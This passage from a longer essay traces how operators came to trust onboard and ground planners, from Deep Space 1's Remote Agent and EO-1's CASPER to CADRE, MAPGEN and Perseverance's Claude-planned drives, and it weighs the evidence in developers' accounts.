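- send ordinary command sequences in some situations and use the planner in others;
- run the planner on the ground as well as on board;
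- force the probe into a stable, predictable state;
- switch off fault responses while they repaired something by hand;
- correct the agent's record of the spacecraft's condition;
- change settings without upsetting a plan;
- follow the probe's health.

In response, the developers let operators edit goals, but several other changes gave operators control without going through the goals. An operator who disagreed with Livingstone's diagnosis could overrule it with a message declaring the device healthy or failed. Operators could also send a message telling the executive to treat a device as unusable even if it was working, for instance to save an ageing data recorder for an important observation. With a third message, they could make the executive drop its plan and enter a chosen standby state.

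Pell and colleagues expected operators to begin with familiar low-level commands and hand over more work as they gained confidence, whereas the prototype would have required them to delegate everything at once. The developers also thought operators would delegate more willingly to an agent that stopped and waited for help when it could not find a plan or kept failing.

The flight experiment included only some of these features, and the project skipped the 12-hour scenario meant as the first step of the gradual path. Bernard and colleagues call this strong evidence that the project already had significant confidence in the software. It is some evidence, since a project with serious doubts could have insisted on the easier test. But the project also had other reasons to skip it: only one week remained, and the longer scenario covered more of what the project wanted to test.

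### Rehearsals and reviews

The flight team had little time to get to know the Remote Agent. After the cutback, the project told the agent's developers to minimize contact with the flight team. The developers negotiated the manager's interfaces in 1997 and then had no other significant dealings with the team until February 1999, three months before the experiment.

The two groups held two dress rehearsals before the flight. The first covered the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario, mainly to practise starting the Remote Agent, which meant setting up the probe's files and memory correctly. The second ran through the whole two-day scenario. Operators watched the key events and took breaks in between, while workstations in the mission control centre displayed data from a testbed with spare flight hardware. The rehearsals exposed several shortcomings in the display software, which the developers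 fixed before the flight. During the experiment, operators followed a similar routine and the developers monitored it around the clock.

Much of the material prepared for operators resembled what they already had with command sequences. One file listed the low-level commands the Remote Agent was likely to issue alongside its high-level activities, so that the right specialists could be at their stations. The subsystem engineers' trace reviews also dealt with commands. Engineers also reviewed English versions of some plan requirements, but these were rules any plan had to satisfy, separate from the goals.

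The flight team was least comfortable with the planner, even though it worked more directly with goals than the Remote Agent's other two main programs. This suggests that readable goals did not win operators over. Operators could understand a request to thrust for at most 12 hours and still not know when the engine would fire or which turns would come first.

To build their confidence, the developers ran an identical copy of the planner on the ground. The ground planner received data from the probe and used a testbed's copies of the navigation software and the software that predicted how long turns would take. Operators could compare its plans and search behaviour with those of the onboard planner.

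Even the developers became uneasy on the first day of the flight, when the planner backtracked much more than it had in a testbed run the day before. Bernard and colleagues concede that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror of the autonomy critics' objections". They knew the goals better than anyone, but they had come to rely on seeing the planner behave as it had in tests. They conclude that people can build confidence in a complex system by testing each kind of behaviour separately, even if they have never seen a particular combination.

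Nayak and colleagues write that the experiment was meant to reduce both the real and the perceived risk of using such software by integrating it with conventional flight software, testing it in layers, and operating it jointly with the flight team. They do not list readable goals among these measures.

### New goals, same code

From January 1999, finding a bug in the Remote Agent no longer meant fixing it. The developers had to take each proposed fix to a change board, explain it down to the lines of code affected, and wait for a vote. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests. Bernard and colleagues say that the rejection rate rose steadily, but their figures suggest a sudden rise at the end:

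| Requests, in order | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Next 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Last 10 | 6 | 60% |

These figures are weak evidence about the flight team's trust, because the board consisted of senior members of the Remote Agent project. The Deep Space 1 project set up its own board closer to the flight, but neither team paper gives figures for it. The record mainly shows that the people who knew the software best were reluctant to change it once little time was left to repeat the tests.

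They were also reluctant to change the domain model, although engineers could read its rules, because each change there meant repeating tests too.

Goals were easier to change. After the project limited thrusting in March 1999, the developers produced the two-day scenario, and both team papers report that the project was very pleased with how quickly they did it.

The most revealing decisions came on Wednesday 19 May, the day after the deadlock. Overnight, within about ten hours, the developers had designed a new six-hour scenario and tested it on the ground along with a small patch for the deadlock. The project accepted the scenario but refused the patch, saying it had not been tested enough. Nayak and colleagues are not surprised by the refusal, but they find it remarkable that the project accepted the scenario and take this as more evidence of its confidence in the Remote Agent.

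The same night's work was enough for goals but not for code, which may mean that the project trusted goals more. Containment alone cannot explain the difference, because the manager could have shut down a patched executive as easily as an unpatched one.

However, refusing a new scenario would have done much more harm than refusing the patch. Without a new scenario, about 30% of the experiment's objectives would have remained unmet, on a mission whose purpose was to test new technology. The six-hour run had a good chance of finishing without the patch, and the developers had prepared and tested a procedure for achieving most of the objectives if the executive stalled again. Installing the patch would have risked a new fault in code that every plan depended on, for a fairly small benefit.

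The developers thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and JPL later described the bug as safe to leave in place for that week's tests. But their estimate relied on experience with the ground testbeds, where testing had not revealed the deadlock before it happened in flight. The flight record alone, one stall in about 20 hours, would suggest roughly a one-in-four chance of another in the next six. A single event is a poor basis for any estimate, but it suggests that the tested back-up procedure was a better reason for going ahead than the developers' estimate.

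The project's decision also fitted normal practice. Operators regularly wrote new command sequences, tried them on a testbed and sent them to the probe without changing the flight software. The six-hour scenario was similar new input, whereas the patch was new code. The project might well have made the same choice if the input had been a conventional sequence. If so, we can learn little about goals in particular from the episode.

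Explicit goals probably saved time. The developers did not have to write and check six hours of timed commands, because the planner could work them out from the new goals while the tested code stayed as it was. This advantage came from keeping the goals separate from the code, not from making them easy for operators to read. Only one or two of the developers knew how to write a mission profile, so the flight team was accepting goals that it could not easily have written itself.

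### The project manager's questions

In August 1997, five months after the cutback, someone asked David Lehman, Deep Space 1's project manager, how the developers could persuade a future science mission to use the Remote Agent. He replied with the questions a manager starting such a mission would ask. Bernard and colleagues answered them after the flight.

| Lehman's question, in brief | The developers' answer, in brief |
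|---|---|
| How does it make my life easier? | It can recover from likely faults without waiting for the ground, which could lower operating costs and reduce the need for antenna time. |
| Is it new? | The component technologies have a long history, but combining them and using them on a spacecraft is new. |
| Why is it the best way to make a spacecraft autonomous? | The developers knew of no other operational agent with an onboard planner. |
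| Flight software teams already get their requirements last. Won't models make this worse? | Models need a lot of early engineering work, but late changes to them have less impact than changes to conventional software. |
| Flight software is hard to test. Won't this be harder? | Teams can test it in layers, but the deadlock showed that the underlying programs needed more validation. |
| Does it help with mission operations, which most projects leave until late? | It forces teams to work out goals and flight rules alongside the software. |
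| Which parts of a mission is it suited to? | The flight showed that it could work during cruise, but the planner was too slow for situations needing a response within seconds or a few minutes. |

Lehman asked mainly about cost, testing and schedule. He did not ask whether operators could read the goals, and the developers did not present this as an advantage. Their answer on mission operations came closest to doing so, but the benefit they described was that people would have to discuss goals and flight rules earlier. On testing, they admitted that correct behaviour is harder to guarantee when subsystems can interact in more ways, and that the Remote Agent does not remove this problem.

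The questions are also among the few signs of the flight team's own views in the two papers, both written entirely by Remote Agent developers. When the developers write that the project had gained confidence, they are usually inferring it from a decision, such as skipping the 12-hour scenario or accepting the six-hour one. They had good access to the people involved, but they also wanted future missions to adopt their software. Neither paper includes interviews with operators or a survey of their views before and after the experiment.

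Nayak and colleagues wrote soon after the flight that they believed NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Garret, also a developer, was much more negative. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the abstract of a talk at Google, Garret (2012) calls the flight a technological success but "a political disaster", and blames it for NASA not having flown an autonomous mission since. The flight team's decisions in May 1999 cannot settle this disagreement, because agreeing to a contained experiment of a few days did not commit anyone to using the software again.

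## How have later spacecraft used onboard planners?

Within five years of the Remote Agent's flight, NASA was running another onboard planner on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite in low Earth orbit, where it worked for more than a decade. Garret overlooked EO-1 when he complained in 2012 that NASA had flown no autonomous mission since 1999. His complaint is more justified for deep space, where Agia and colleagues, writing in 2024, knew of no spacecraft that had operated autonomously from end to end for extended parts of a mission.

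### Earth Observing-1

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new imaging instruments. After its main mission ended, engineers added the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which let the satellite choose some of its own observations. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the experiment's three parts. Image analysis software looked for events such as eruptions and floods. A planner called CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) decided what the satellite would do and when. An executive written in the Spacecraft Command Language (SCL) turned the plan into commands.

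The EO-1 team handed control to the onboard software in steps. In March 2003 the software only detected clouds in images. In July the spacecraft carried out commands that CASPER had generated on the ground, and in October the onboard software took a calibration image and sent it to Earth without help. From April 2004 it could analyse an image and order another, and it met all its success criteria on 14 May. Deep Space 1's engineers had planned a similar progression but lost the time they needed for it.

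### From an image to a new goal

Scientists sent EO-1 a list of places to monitor. The image analysis software could then add goals of its own. An early case was Mount Erebus in Antarctica, where, according to JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano*, the software detected heat from the lava lake at the summit and reprogrammed the camera to take more pictures. Chien and colleagues' description of the system gives the steps behind a detection like this:

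1. The volcano is on the list of targets, so CASPER plans an image of it, including the turn towards it and the preparation of the instruments and data recorder.
2. Hyperion, an instrument that measures 220 bands of visible and infrared light, images a strip of ground 7.7 km wide and more than 50 km long. The recorder stores all the data.
3. The processor reads back about 30 km of the strip in only 12 of the bands, because it cannot handle more.
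4. A detector searches for the infrared peaks that hot lava produces and gives the scene a score. Volcanic activity typically fills 5 to 30 pixels of a 256 by 1,024 image.
5. If the detector finds activity, the analysis software sends CASPER a goal to image the volcano again.
6. CASPER fits the new image into its plan, and SCL issues the commands.
7. EO-1 takes the follow-up image on a later orbit, and the software analyses that one too.

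EO-1 had at least ten chances to image a given place every 16 days, so it could usually take a follow-up image within a few days. JPL notes that scientists could otherwise take months to learn that a remote volcano was active. The analysis also saved radio time, because sending only the volcanic pixels and the most useful bands reduced the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Other detectors produced goals in different ways. For floods, the software counted land and water pixels and compared them with an earlier image of the same place. If the water had spread, it could give CASPER a goal to image the neighbouring areas on later orbits and find the edge of the flood. For lakes, it calculated the share of ice among the ice and water pixels. In a simulated run, an image of Kilauea in Hawaii was 19.6% cloudy, above the 10% limit, so CASPER scheduled another attempt.

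People decided in advance what EO-1 should do after each result. In Chien and colleagues' volcano scenario, the spacecraft doesn't send a picture to Earth if the volcano is quiet. JPL's project page describes a different rule, under which EO-1 gets a goal for the next target on the list if the volcano is quiet.

Letting software write goals also created a new way for a goal to be wrong. On Deep Space 1, AutoNAV chose asteroids from a prepared file, but EO-1's detectors had to interpret partly calibrated images of the ground. A false detection would have given CASPER a valid request for a useless image. CASPER could check whether the satellite had enough power and memory to take the image, but not whether the hot pixels were lava.

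### How CASPER repaired a plan

The Remote Agent built each plan from the starting state and the goals. CASPER started from its existing plan, made any changes the new goals required, and then fixed the problems this caused. Chien and colleagues call this iterative repair.

A conflict is any violation of a constraint, such as two activities that together need more power than the satellite has. CASPER picks one conflict and a way to resolve it. It can move, add or remove an activity, break one down into more detailed steps, or replace detailed steps with a more general activity. It then looks for remaining conflicts, including any the repair caused, and repeats the process until there are none.

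In an invented example, the recorder holds ten units of data. The plan already includes a six-unit lake image at 10:00 and a transmission to Earth at 12:00. A detection on an earlier orbit then adds a six-unit volcano image at 11:00.

| Step | Conflict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recorder would need 12 units at 11:00 but holds only ten | Add a transmission of the lake image from 10:35 to 10:45, when a ground station is in view |
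| 2 | The turn to the volcano, from 10:42 to 10:50, overlaps with the new transmission | Move the turn to 10:47–10:55 |
| 3 | None | Stop |

The lake image and the midday transmission stay where they were. If no ground station had been in view before 11:00, CASPER might have had to delete one of the images.

Repairing the existing plan suited EO-1 because its circumstances kept changing slightly. For example, its instruments often recorded for several seconds longer than planned, which left less free memory than CASPER had predicted. CASPER updated its plan with the measured value and repaired any resulting conflicts. However, this kind of search can fail to find a plan when one exists, and it cannot prove that none exists.

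CASPER also had to run on a very slow computer. The autonomy software could use about half of a 12 MHz processor, and CASPER had 32 megabytes of working memory. A week's operations included about 100 observations, which expanded into some 7,800 activities, or 78 per requested image. Storing the whole week in full detail would have taken about 224 megabytes, so CASPER kept a rough plan for the week, worked out the details only about six hours ahead, and deleted activities once they were over. Planning still took tens of minutes, not much faster than on Deep Space 1, but the work was spread more evenly because CASPER changed the plan a little at a time.

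### Four layers of checks

EO-1 had cost more than $100 million. Chien and colleagues report that its engineers put the same safety rules into several layers wherever they could, rather than relying on the planner alone to keep the spacecraft safe.

| Layer | Instruments left on too long | Instruments exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Checks that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command soon enough | Checks where the satellite will point while the instrument covers are open |
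| CASPER | Plans the two commands together, within the permitted interval | Plans turns only when the covers are closed |
| SCL | Switches off an instrument that has been on too long | Refuses to start a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the Sun |

Before passing on each command, SCL checked, for instance, that the radio was in the right mode and that the battery would keep a safe margin. The flight software received commands in the same form as those from the ground, and its fault protection worked independently. The autonomy software ran on a separate processor from the one that controlled the satellite.

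The layers were less independent than they appear in the table. Engineers generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, so a wrong limit in the model could appear in both programs. This saved work and kept them consistent, but it left only the operations team and the flight software to catch such errors. The Remote Agent's plan checker had the same weakness.

Testing new builds remained slow. Each build typically needed 100 system-level tests on workstations before moving to more realistic testbeds, and fixing the problems could take several hundred runs over weeks or months. Adding a new volcano to the list of targets did not require a new build.

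The software was also fairly easy to move to another spacecraft. Its developers had designed it for Techsat-21, a radar satellite that was cancelled. To move it to EO-1, they had to replace the image analysis and integrate the software with a different operating system, but they kept CASPER and SCL. This supports the Remote Agent team's view that several missions could share such programs.

### What did EO-1 achieve?

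The Autonomous Sciencecraft guided EO-1 for more than 12 years, according to SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*. NASA decommissioned the satellite in spring 2017.

JPL's totals for the mission show how much of this work depended on onboard analysis:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Images taken | 67,104 |
| Images requested through the sensorweb | 5,971 |
| Onboard science scenarios carried out | 1,470 |
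| Positive triggers in those scenarios | 257 |

About one scenario in six produced a positive trigger. The sensorweb, a network that turned alerts from other satellites and ground instruments into image requests, led to about 23 images for every onboard trigger. One of its last successes was at Erta Ale, an Ethiopian volcano where a fissure opened on 21 January 2017. Another satellite detected the activity, and the software ordered images before volcanologists asked for them.

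These figures are strong evidence that a planner could handle a steady stream of new requests for years, but weaker evidence for onboard detection, which most images did not involve. JPL does not report how many of the 257 triggers were false, how many events the detectors missed, or how many more useful images EO-1 took than it would have under conventional operation. CASPER also shared the planning with ASPEN, a related program on the ground that prepared schedules for CASPER to revise on board.

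### IPEX and ASTERIA

CASPER flew again on the Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a satellite about ten centimetres on each side that operated from December 2013 to January 2015. IPEX took pictures with small cameras, classified them on board and produced summaries to send to Earth. CASPER replanned this work to fit the available storage, processor time, power and radio time. IPEX was meant to rehearse operations for HyspIRI, a proposed Earth-observing mission. It tested the planning and image processing in flight but did not carry HyspIRI's instruments, which would have produced far more data.

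ASTERIA was a briefcase-sized space telescope that JPL operated from late 2017 until it lost contact in December 2019. It is associated with MEXEC (Multi-mission EXECutive), a newer JPL program that combines a planner and an executive. Agia and colleagues list ASTERIA's flexible execution of task plans among the capabilities demonstrated in space. This is evidence that ASTERIA could carry out a plan with some freedom over timing, but not that it made a new plan in flight. The best-documented tests of MEXEC's planning took place on the ground, in preparation for a mission to the Moon.

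### CADRE: three rovers and one planner

The Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE) mission will send three small rovers and a fixed base station to the Reiner Gamma region on the near side of the Moon. In *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments. In one, operators send the boundary of an area, and the rovers divide the area among themselves and map everything they can reach. In the other, operators specify a destination, the distances to keep between the rovers, and how far those distances may vary. The rovers drive there in formation while taking radar measurements of the ground beneath them.

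The second request closely fits the Remote Agent's definition of a goal, because the rovers have to maintain a condition throughout the drive. If one rover cannot stay within its assigned corridor, the others must stop while the software plans a new route for the whole team.

One member of the team plans for all four. Every ten seconds, the software checks which one should lead, favouring whichever is furthest from its temperature and power limits. The leader's planner uses MEXEC's description of each task, which includes:

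- a command that starts it;
- an expected duration;
- constraints, such as a minimum battery charge or another task that must finish first;
- expected effects, such as draining the battery and heating the processor.

The planner can only use tasks that engineers wrote in advance, including sharing maps, planning a route, driving, stopping early and shutting down. When something changes, the planner removes every task it has not yet sent to a rover, reads the current state, and places the tasks again in order of priority, rejecting any that would break a constraint. This is closer to rebuilding a plan than to repairing one, as CASPER does, but the plans are short. A timer that the software cannot override shuts the whole team down after each 25-minute working period.

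Frequent replanning also makes up for a crude model. Around lunar noon, the rovers can drive for only a few minutes before their processors exceed 65 °C. In simulations, the temperature rose steeply for about two minutes and then levelled off, but MEXEC can represent only a constant rate of change. The team kept the constant-rate model because replanning from new temperature readings corrected most of the error. The Remote Agent planned far too slowly to correct errors this way.

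Each rover also has a controller that can delay or refuse a task if its own readings show that the task is unsafe. This protects the rover from a plan based on old information, but it does not fully solve the problem of delayed messages. If one rover fails during a formation drive, the others might continue for a while before the leader can stop them. Rabideau and colleagues suspect that no design could remove this problem completely.

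All the published results come from tests on Earth. In simulation, the team made each task start late, run late, end early or fail wherever that was possible, and found several bugs in the task definitions. Test rovers then explored outdoor areas of up to 22 by 13 metres and drove in formation to points 6 to 20 metres away. The rovers that will go to the Moon were not driven outdoors. They stayed still in a cleanroom for tests lasting over nine hours, which checked planning with their real temperature and battery sensors.

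As of early December 2026, CADRE had not launched. NASA has shipped the rovers from JPL to the site where engineers will attach them to their lander. In *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, Kanjumba (2026) expected them to leave in late 2026 on the IM-3 mission and spend about two weeks mapping. But NASA (2026) reported in August that engineers still had to install and test-fire the lander's engine, and the agency's *Moon Base* launch schedule now gives early 2027. In November, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (Jspace News, 2026) quoted the lander company's chief executive as planning a March or April launch for the relay satellite that will travel with IM-3.

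### Do operators state outcomes or choose activities?

Operators of all these spacecraft could leave some timing decisions to onboard software, but some had to specify more of the work than others.

| Spacecraft | What people supply | What onboard software works out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | Results, such as hours of thrusting or orbit determination | The targets, supporting activities and times |
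| EO-1 | Places to image, detectors to run and responses to their results | Follow-up requests, supporting activities and times |
| IPEX | Pictures to take and data to produce | How to fit the work into the available resources |
| ASTERIA | Task plans | When to carry out each task |
| CADRE | An area to explore, or a destination and formation | The routes, and the times of tasks that engineers defined in advance |

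EO-1 is the closest to the Remote Agent. "Image this volcano" is a more specific request than "determine the orbit" because it names the observation, but CASPER still had to derive dozens of activities from it. The instruction to keep watching and look again after an eruption is closer to a stated outcome, but people had chosen that response beforehand, and the software did not itself work out that another picture would be useful.

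CADRE is harder to classify because its operators can state an outcome, but its planner only schedules tasks from a fixed set. Kanjumba describes the operators as giving the rovers a single instruction to work out among themselves how to explore. Separate navigation software divides up the area and chooses the routes.

An operator can check the boundary of CADRE's area on a map, but the bugs found in simulation were in the task definitions, which are not part of the operator's request. Perseverance's planner also schedules activities that people have chosen, but its operators choose them for each plan and can see them directly.

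### What operators would need

A planner that changes its own plan also makes it harder for people to know what happened. Each of CASPER's regular status messages had room for only 248 bytes, and EO-1's engineers used 224 of them to report the planner's health, the changes it made to the plan, and any readings that differed from its predictions. With this record, they could replay CASPER's decisions on a testbed if they could recreate its starting state.

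The messages showed which conflict CASPER picked and how it resolved that conflict, but not the alternatives it rejected or the rules that guided the choice. Log files listed the alternatives, but operators had to request those files separately. If CASPER had become stuck in a loop, the team could not have told where in the program it was.

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, studied the problem for a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where signals take hours and a flyby is over quickly. In one of their eight scenarios, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when it detects a plume rising from the surface, so it changes its plan to observe the plume while losing as little of the map as possible. In another, the camera resets during mapping, and the software replans to cover as much ground as it can in the time left.

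Before a flyby, scientists and engineers would enter their goals and rank them. They could enter more goals than the spacecraft had time for, knowing that it would probably skip the lowest-ranked ones. A quick simulation would show whether the goals were roughly feasible. More detailed simulations would then predict many possible outcomes, grouped by similarity, so the team could look for cases where the spacecraft came close to a limit or missed an important observation. The team would adjust the goals and rerun the simulations until it was satisfied.

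Castano and colleagues consider this cycle of predicting and adjusting essential to building trust. Deep Space 1's developers ran a copy of their planner on the ground for similar reasons. A ranked list can clearly show that the plume matters more than the map, but it doesn't show how much of the map would be lost by observing a plume.

After the flyby, a different group would have to reconstruct the spacecraft's condition and explain its decisions. To explain a gap in the map, for example, they would need to know what priorities the scientists had set, whether the camera had reset, and whether the software had identified something as a plume. They would also need to look for faults hidden by successful replanning, since a camera that reset and then recovered might leave a nearly complete map and no obvious sign of a problem.

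Castano and colleagues proposed displays for both groups and tried mock-ups with JPL operators and scientists. They concluded that the approach was suitable but called the results preliminary. They left automatic explanations of predicted problems, and advice on changing the goals to avoid them, for future work.

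## How have Mars rover operators used planners on Earth?

NASA has also used planning software on Earth, where people can review and change a plan before sending it to the spacecraft. In 2004, the operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity began using MAPGEN, a planner that enforced declared rules, as the Remote Agent's planner had. In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove two routes proposed by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Claude had learned from data, and engineers could not trace its choice of route to declared rules.

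### Planning each sol with MAPGEN

Spirit and Opportunity each needed a new plan every sol. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, report that the ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on the next sol's work and prepare the commands. Scientists requested more observations than a rover could make so that the final plan would leave little time or energy unused. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner combined these requests with engineering tasks into a plan and presented it at an approval meeting. The team then turned the approved plan into conventional command sequences, which were sent to the rovers without the scientists' goals.

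MAPGEN stands for Mixed-initiative Activity Plan Generator, where "mixed-initiative" means that a person and a program build the plan together. MAPGEN combined two older programs. APGEN, a plan editor from JPL, displayed the activities and simulated their use of resources, but it could only report broken rules, not help fix them. EUROPA, a planning framework from Ames that descended from the Remote Agent's planning technology, did the reasoning. Like the Remote Agent's planner, it represented activities and states as intervals whose start and end times could remain open.

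The constraints on a plan came from three places:

- The domain model contained permanent rules. For example, the rover's computer had to be on during a drive, and the arm could not move while the rover was moving.
- Scientists added constraints for a particular sol, such as taking several measurements of the atmosphere at least 30 minutes apart.
- The planner added its own decisions about order. If the arm and the wheels could not move at the same time, one activity had to go first, and the planner picked which.

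APGEN had no way to enter the scientists' constraints, so the developers built a separate Constraint Editor for them.

### Enforcing rules while people moved activities

In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. When an operator dragged the activity later, MAPGEN stopped it at 10:30, whereas an ordinary editor would let the operator schedule it for 11:00 and then report the mistake.

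EUROPA calculated the earliest and latest times each activity could occur in a complete, valid schedule. When the operator put an activity down, MAPGEN moved any others that depended on it.

In an invented example, a one-hour drive must finish by 13:30, and 40 minutes of arm work cannot overlap with it. The planner has scheduled the arm work for 10:30 and the drive for 11:30. The drive must start by 12:30, so the operator cannot drag the start of the arm work past 11:50. If the operator drags it to 11:40, the arm work will finish at 12:20, and MAPGEN will push the drive back to 12:20.

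That limit exists only because the planner happened to schedule the arm work first. The operator might prefer to do it after the drive, so MAPGEN also offered a "super-move", which suspended the planner's ordering decisions until the operator had placed the activity. The operator could then move the arm work to 13:00 and leave the drive at 11:30. The rule against moving the arm during a drive still applied.

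MAPGEN also tried to change the plan as little as possible. It kept the times the operator had last seen or chosen in a reference schedule, and displayed a valid schedule close to those times. In the first move above, the drive could have started anywhere from 12:20 to 12:30, and 12:20 was closest to its old time. The reference schedule itself could break the rules, so an operator could sketch a rough plan and have MAPGEN turn it into a valid one.

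### Which automatic functions did operators use?

Operators kept a list, called the hopper, of requests that were not yet in the plan. They could ask MAPGEN to schedule them in three ways.

| Function | What the operator chose | What MAPGEN chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | Nothing beyond the requests and their priorities | Which requests to include, and when |
| Plan selected goals | The requests to add next | Their times |
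| Place selected goals | One activity and an approximate time | A valid time as close to it as possible |

The search behind these functions avoided the thrashing that had affected the Remote Agent's planner by limiting the search effort for each activity according to its priority. If MAPGEN reached the limit, it left the activity out and moved on. It could therefore reject an activity that would have fitted, but the operator did not have to wait while it tried every possibility.

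Operators rarely used "plan all". Bresina and colleagues report that it worked well and fitted in nearly as many observations as possible, but that its plans had no intuitive structure. The person serving as Tactical Activity Planner had to explain and defend the plan at the approval meeting, and early user tests had shown that a fully automated plan was too hard to analyse in the time available. Operators preferred to add a few requests at a time. This often led to a similar plan, but they understood it because they had seen it develop, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

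"Plan all" also lacked information about what made a plan good. Scientists could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but they could not specify in MAPGEN that it should be as close to noon as possible. The developers considered it infeasible to write down all of the scientists' preferences, such as which observations to cut first and how to spread out energy use, so people still had to choose among the plans that met the constraints.

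When MAPGEN could not fit something into the plan, its explanation was of little use to operators. It could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which helped people who were editing the scientists' constraints. During planning, however, the list could contain hundreds of constraints, many of them ordering decisions that the operator had never seen. Each constraint was explicit, but there were too many for a person to follow under time pressure. Only the developers used these lists, for debugging, and they later found ways to shorten typical examples by a factor of ten.

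Operators also wanted to break rules temporarily while they worked on a plan, and to protect part of it from automatic changes. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

### Did MAPGEN increase the science?

Ai-Chang and colleagues conclude that MAPGEN let engineers build plans that achieved "more science in less time than they otherwise could have". They give no measurements of the science gained or the time saved. To test the claim, operators could have planned the same sols with and without MAPGEN, then compared the observations and working hours. Both rovers used MAPGEN, so neither could serve as the comparison.

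The claim that "plan all" was close to optimal does not show how the software's plans compared with those people would have made by hand, because it measures them only against the best possible plans. The claim is also based on the number of observations, regardless of their value, and it concerns a function that operators mostly avoided.

MAPGEN's continued use is better evidence that it was helpful, though still limited. According to Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, MAPGEN was still producing plans for both rovers after more than two years, and its lessons influenced M-SLICE, a ground system planned for what became the Curiosity mission. Because MAPGEN was a required part of the ground system, its continued use shows only that the team could work with it and saw no need to replace it. All these accounts also come from its developers.

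### The two drives planned with Claude

MAPGEN could schedule a drive, but people chose the route. Specialists called rover planners study the terrain and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On Perseverance, navigation software called AutoNav (a different program from Deep Space 1's AutoNAV) can then find a path from one waypoint to the next. Each waypoint is in effect a small goal for AutoNav, since it specifies a position to reach but not the steering commands for getting there. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the onboard scheduler that sets the time of the drive.

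For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, Claude proposed the waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the main steps:

1. JPL engineers gave Claude data and advice accumulated over years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures from a camera orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
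3. It put together a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised its own route and revised the waypoints.
4. It wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.
5. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation, reviewed the route and made some changes before sending it to Mars.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

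The end of each route, the waypoints and the commands were explicit, so engineers could plot the waypoints on a map and read the commands line by line. They had no comparable record of why Claude put a waypoint in one place rather than five metres to the left. Claude's criticisms of its own route may have included reasons, but the reasons a language model writes down did not necessarily determine its answer. Neither account includes those criticisms or the advice that the engineers supplied.

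JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths that AutoNav, the rover's onboard software, evaluated during the second drive. Rover planners use this display to see why AutoNav chose one path over the others. It does not explain Claude's waypoints.

### What the engineers checked and changed

The simulation was a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover that engineers use daily to check its commands. According to JPL, engineers verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables (quantities a rover measures and reports) to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

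The number indicates how detailed the simulation was, but not how many separate ways a route could fail the check. Many of the variables would change together as the simulated rover moved. Neither account specifies how many variables had limits, or how accurately the simulation represented loose ground. A simulation can also predict only the hazards that are in its terrain map.

Anthropic says the plans needed only minor changes, and describes one. Images from Perseverance's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the rover planners divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

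JPL's article says in its introduction that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, and later that Claude used the same imagery and data as those planners do. Anthropic's account contradicts both statements. It is more credible on this point because it is more specific and makes Anthropic's own product look less independent.

The rover also had protections besides Claude's route. Maimone, Verma and colleagues explain in *Roving on the Edge* that in its standard self-driving mode, the rover avoids obstacles it sees with its cameras and "keepout zones" that rover planners have marked in advance. By 11 December 2025, it had covered about 75% of its distance in this mode. They also report that it had done more than 90% of its driving autonomously, but this figure probably includes drives on which it mapped the terrain but followed a path sent from Earth. On the second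 Claude drive, at least, the rover was choosing among paths itself. The two successes are therefore evidence for the combination of Claude's proposal, human corrections and onboard steering, and cannot show how safe Claude's route would have been without the corrections and steering.

Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to cut route-planning time in half and make drives more consistent, but it does not explain how the engineers arrived at this estimate. Measuring the saving would require counting the time spent preparing the advice and checking the result, as well as the time Claude takes to write a route.

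The method does not appear to have become routine. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) still describes the waypoints as selected by rover planners on Earth. Maimone and colleagues do not mention the two drives in their review of the rover's operations, although it covers the sols of both drives.

### Declared constraints and checked proposals

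Confirming a rule in MAPGEN helped with every later plan. For example, once engineers had established that the arm must not move during a drive, and that the software enforced this correctly, nobody had to check for that mistake each sol. But a missing or wrong rule could also affect every plan, as it could with the Remote Agent and its automatic plan checker. MAPGEN's operators also relied on later checks, because APGEN could detect some resource problems only by simulating a plan, and the team still had to validate the command sequences.

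Claude's routes had no such guarantee, so each one needed its own check. Two successful drives are little evidence that the next will succeed, because a method that failed on one drive in four would still succeed on two in a row more than half the time.

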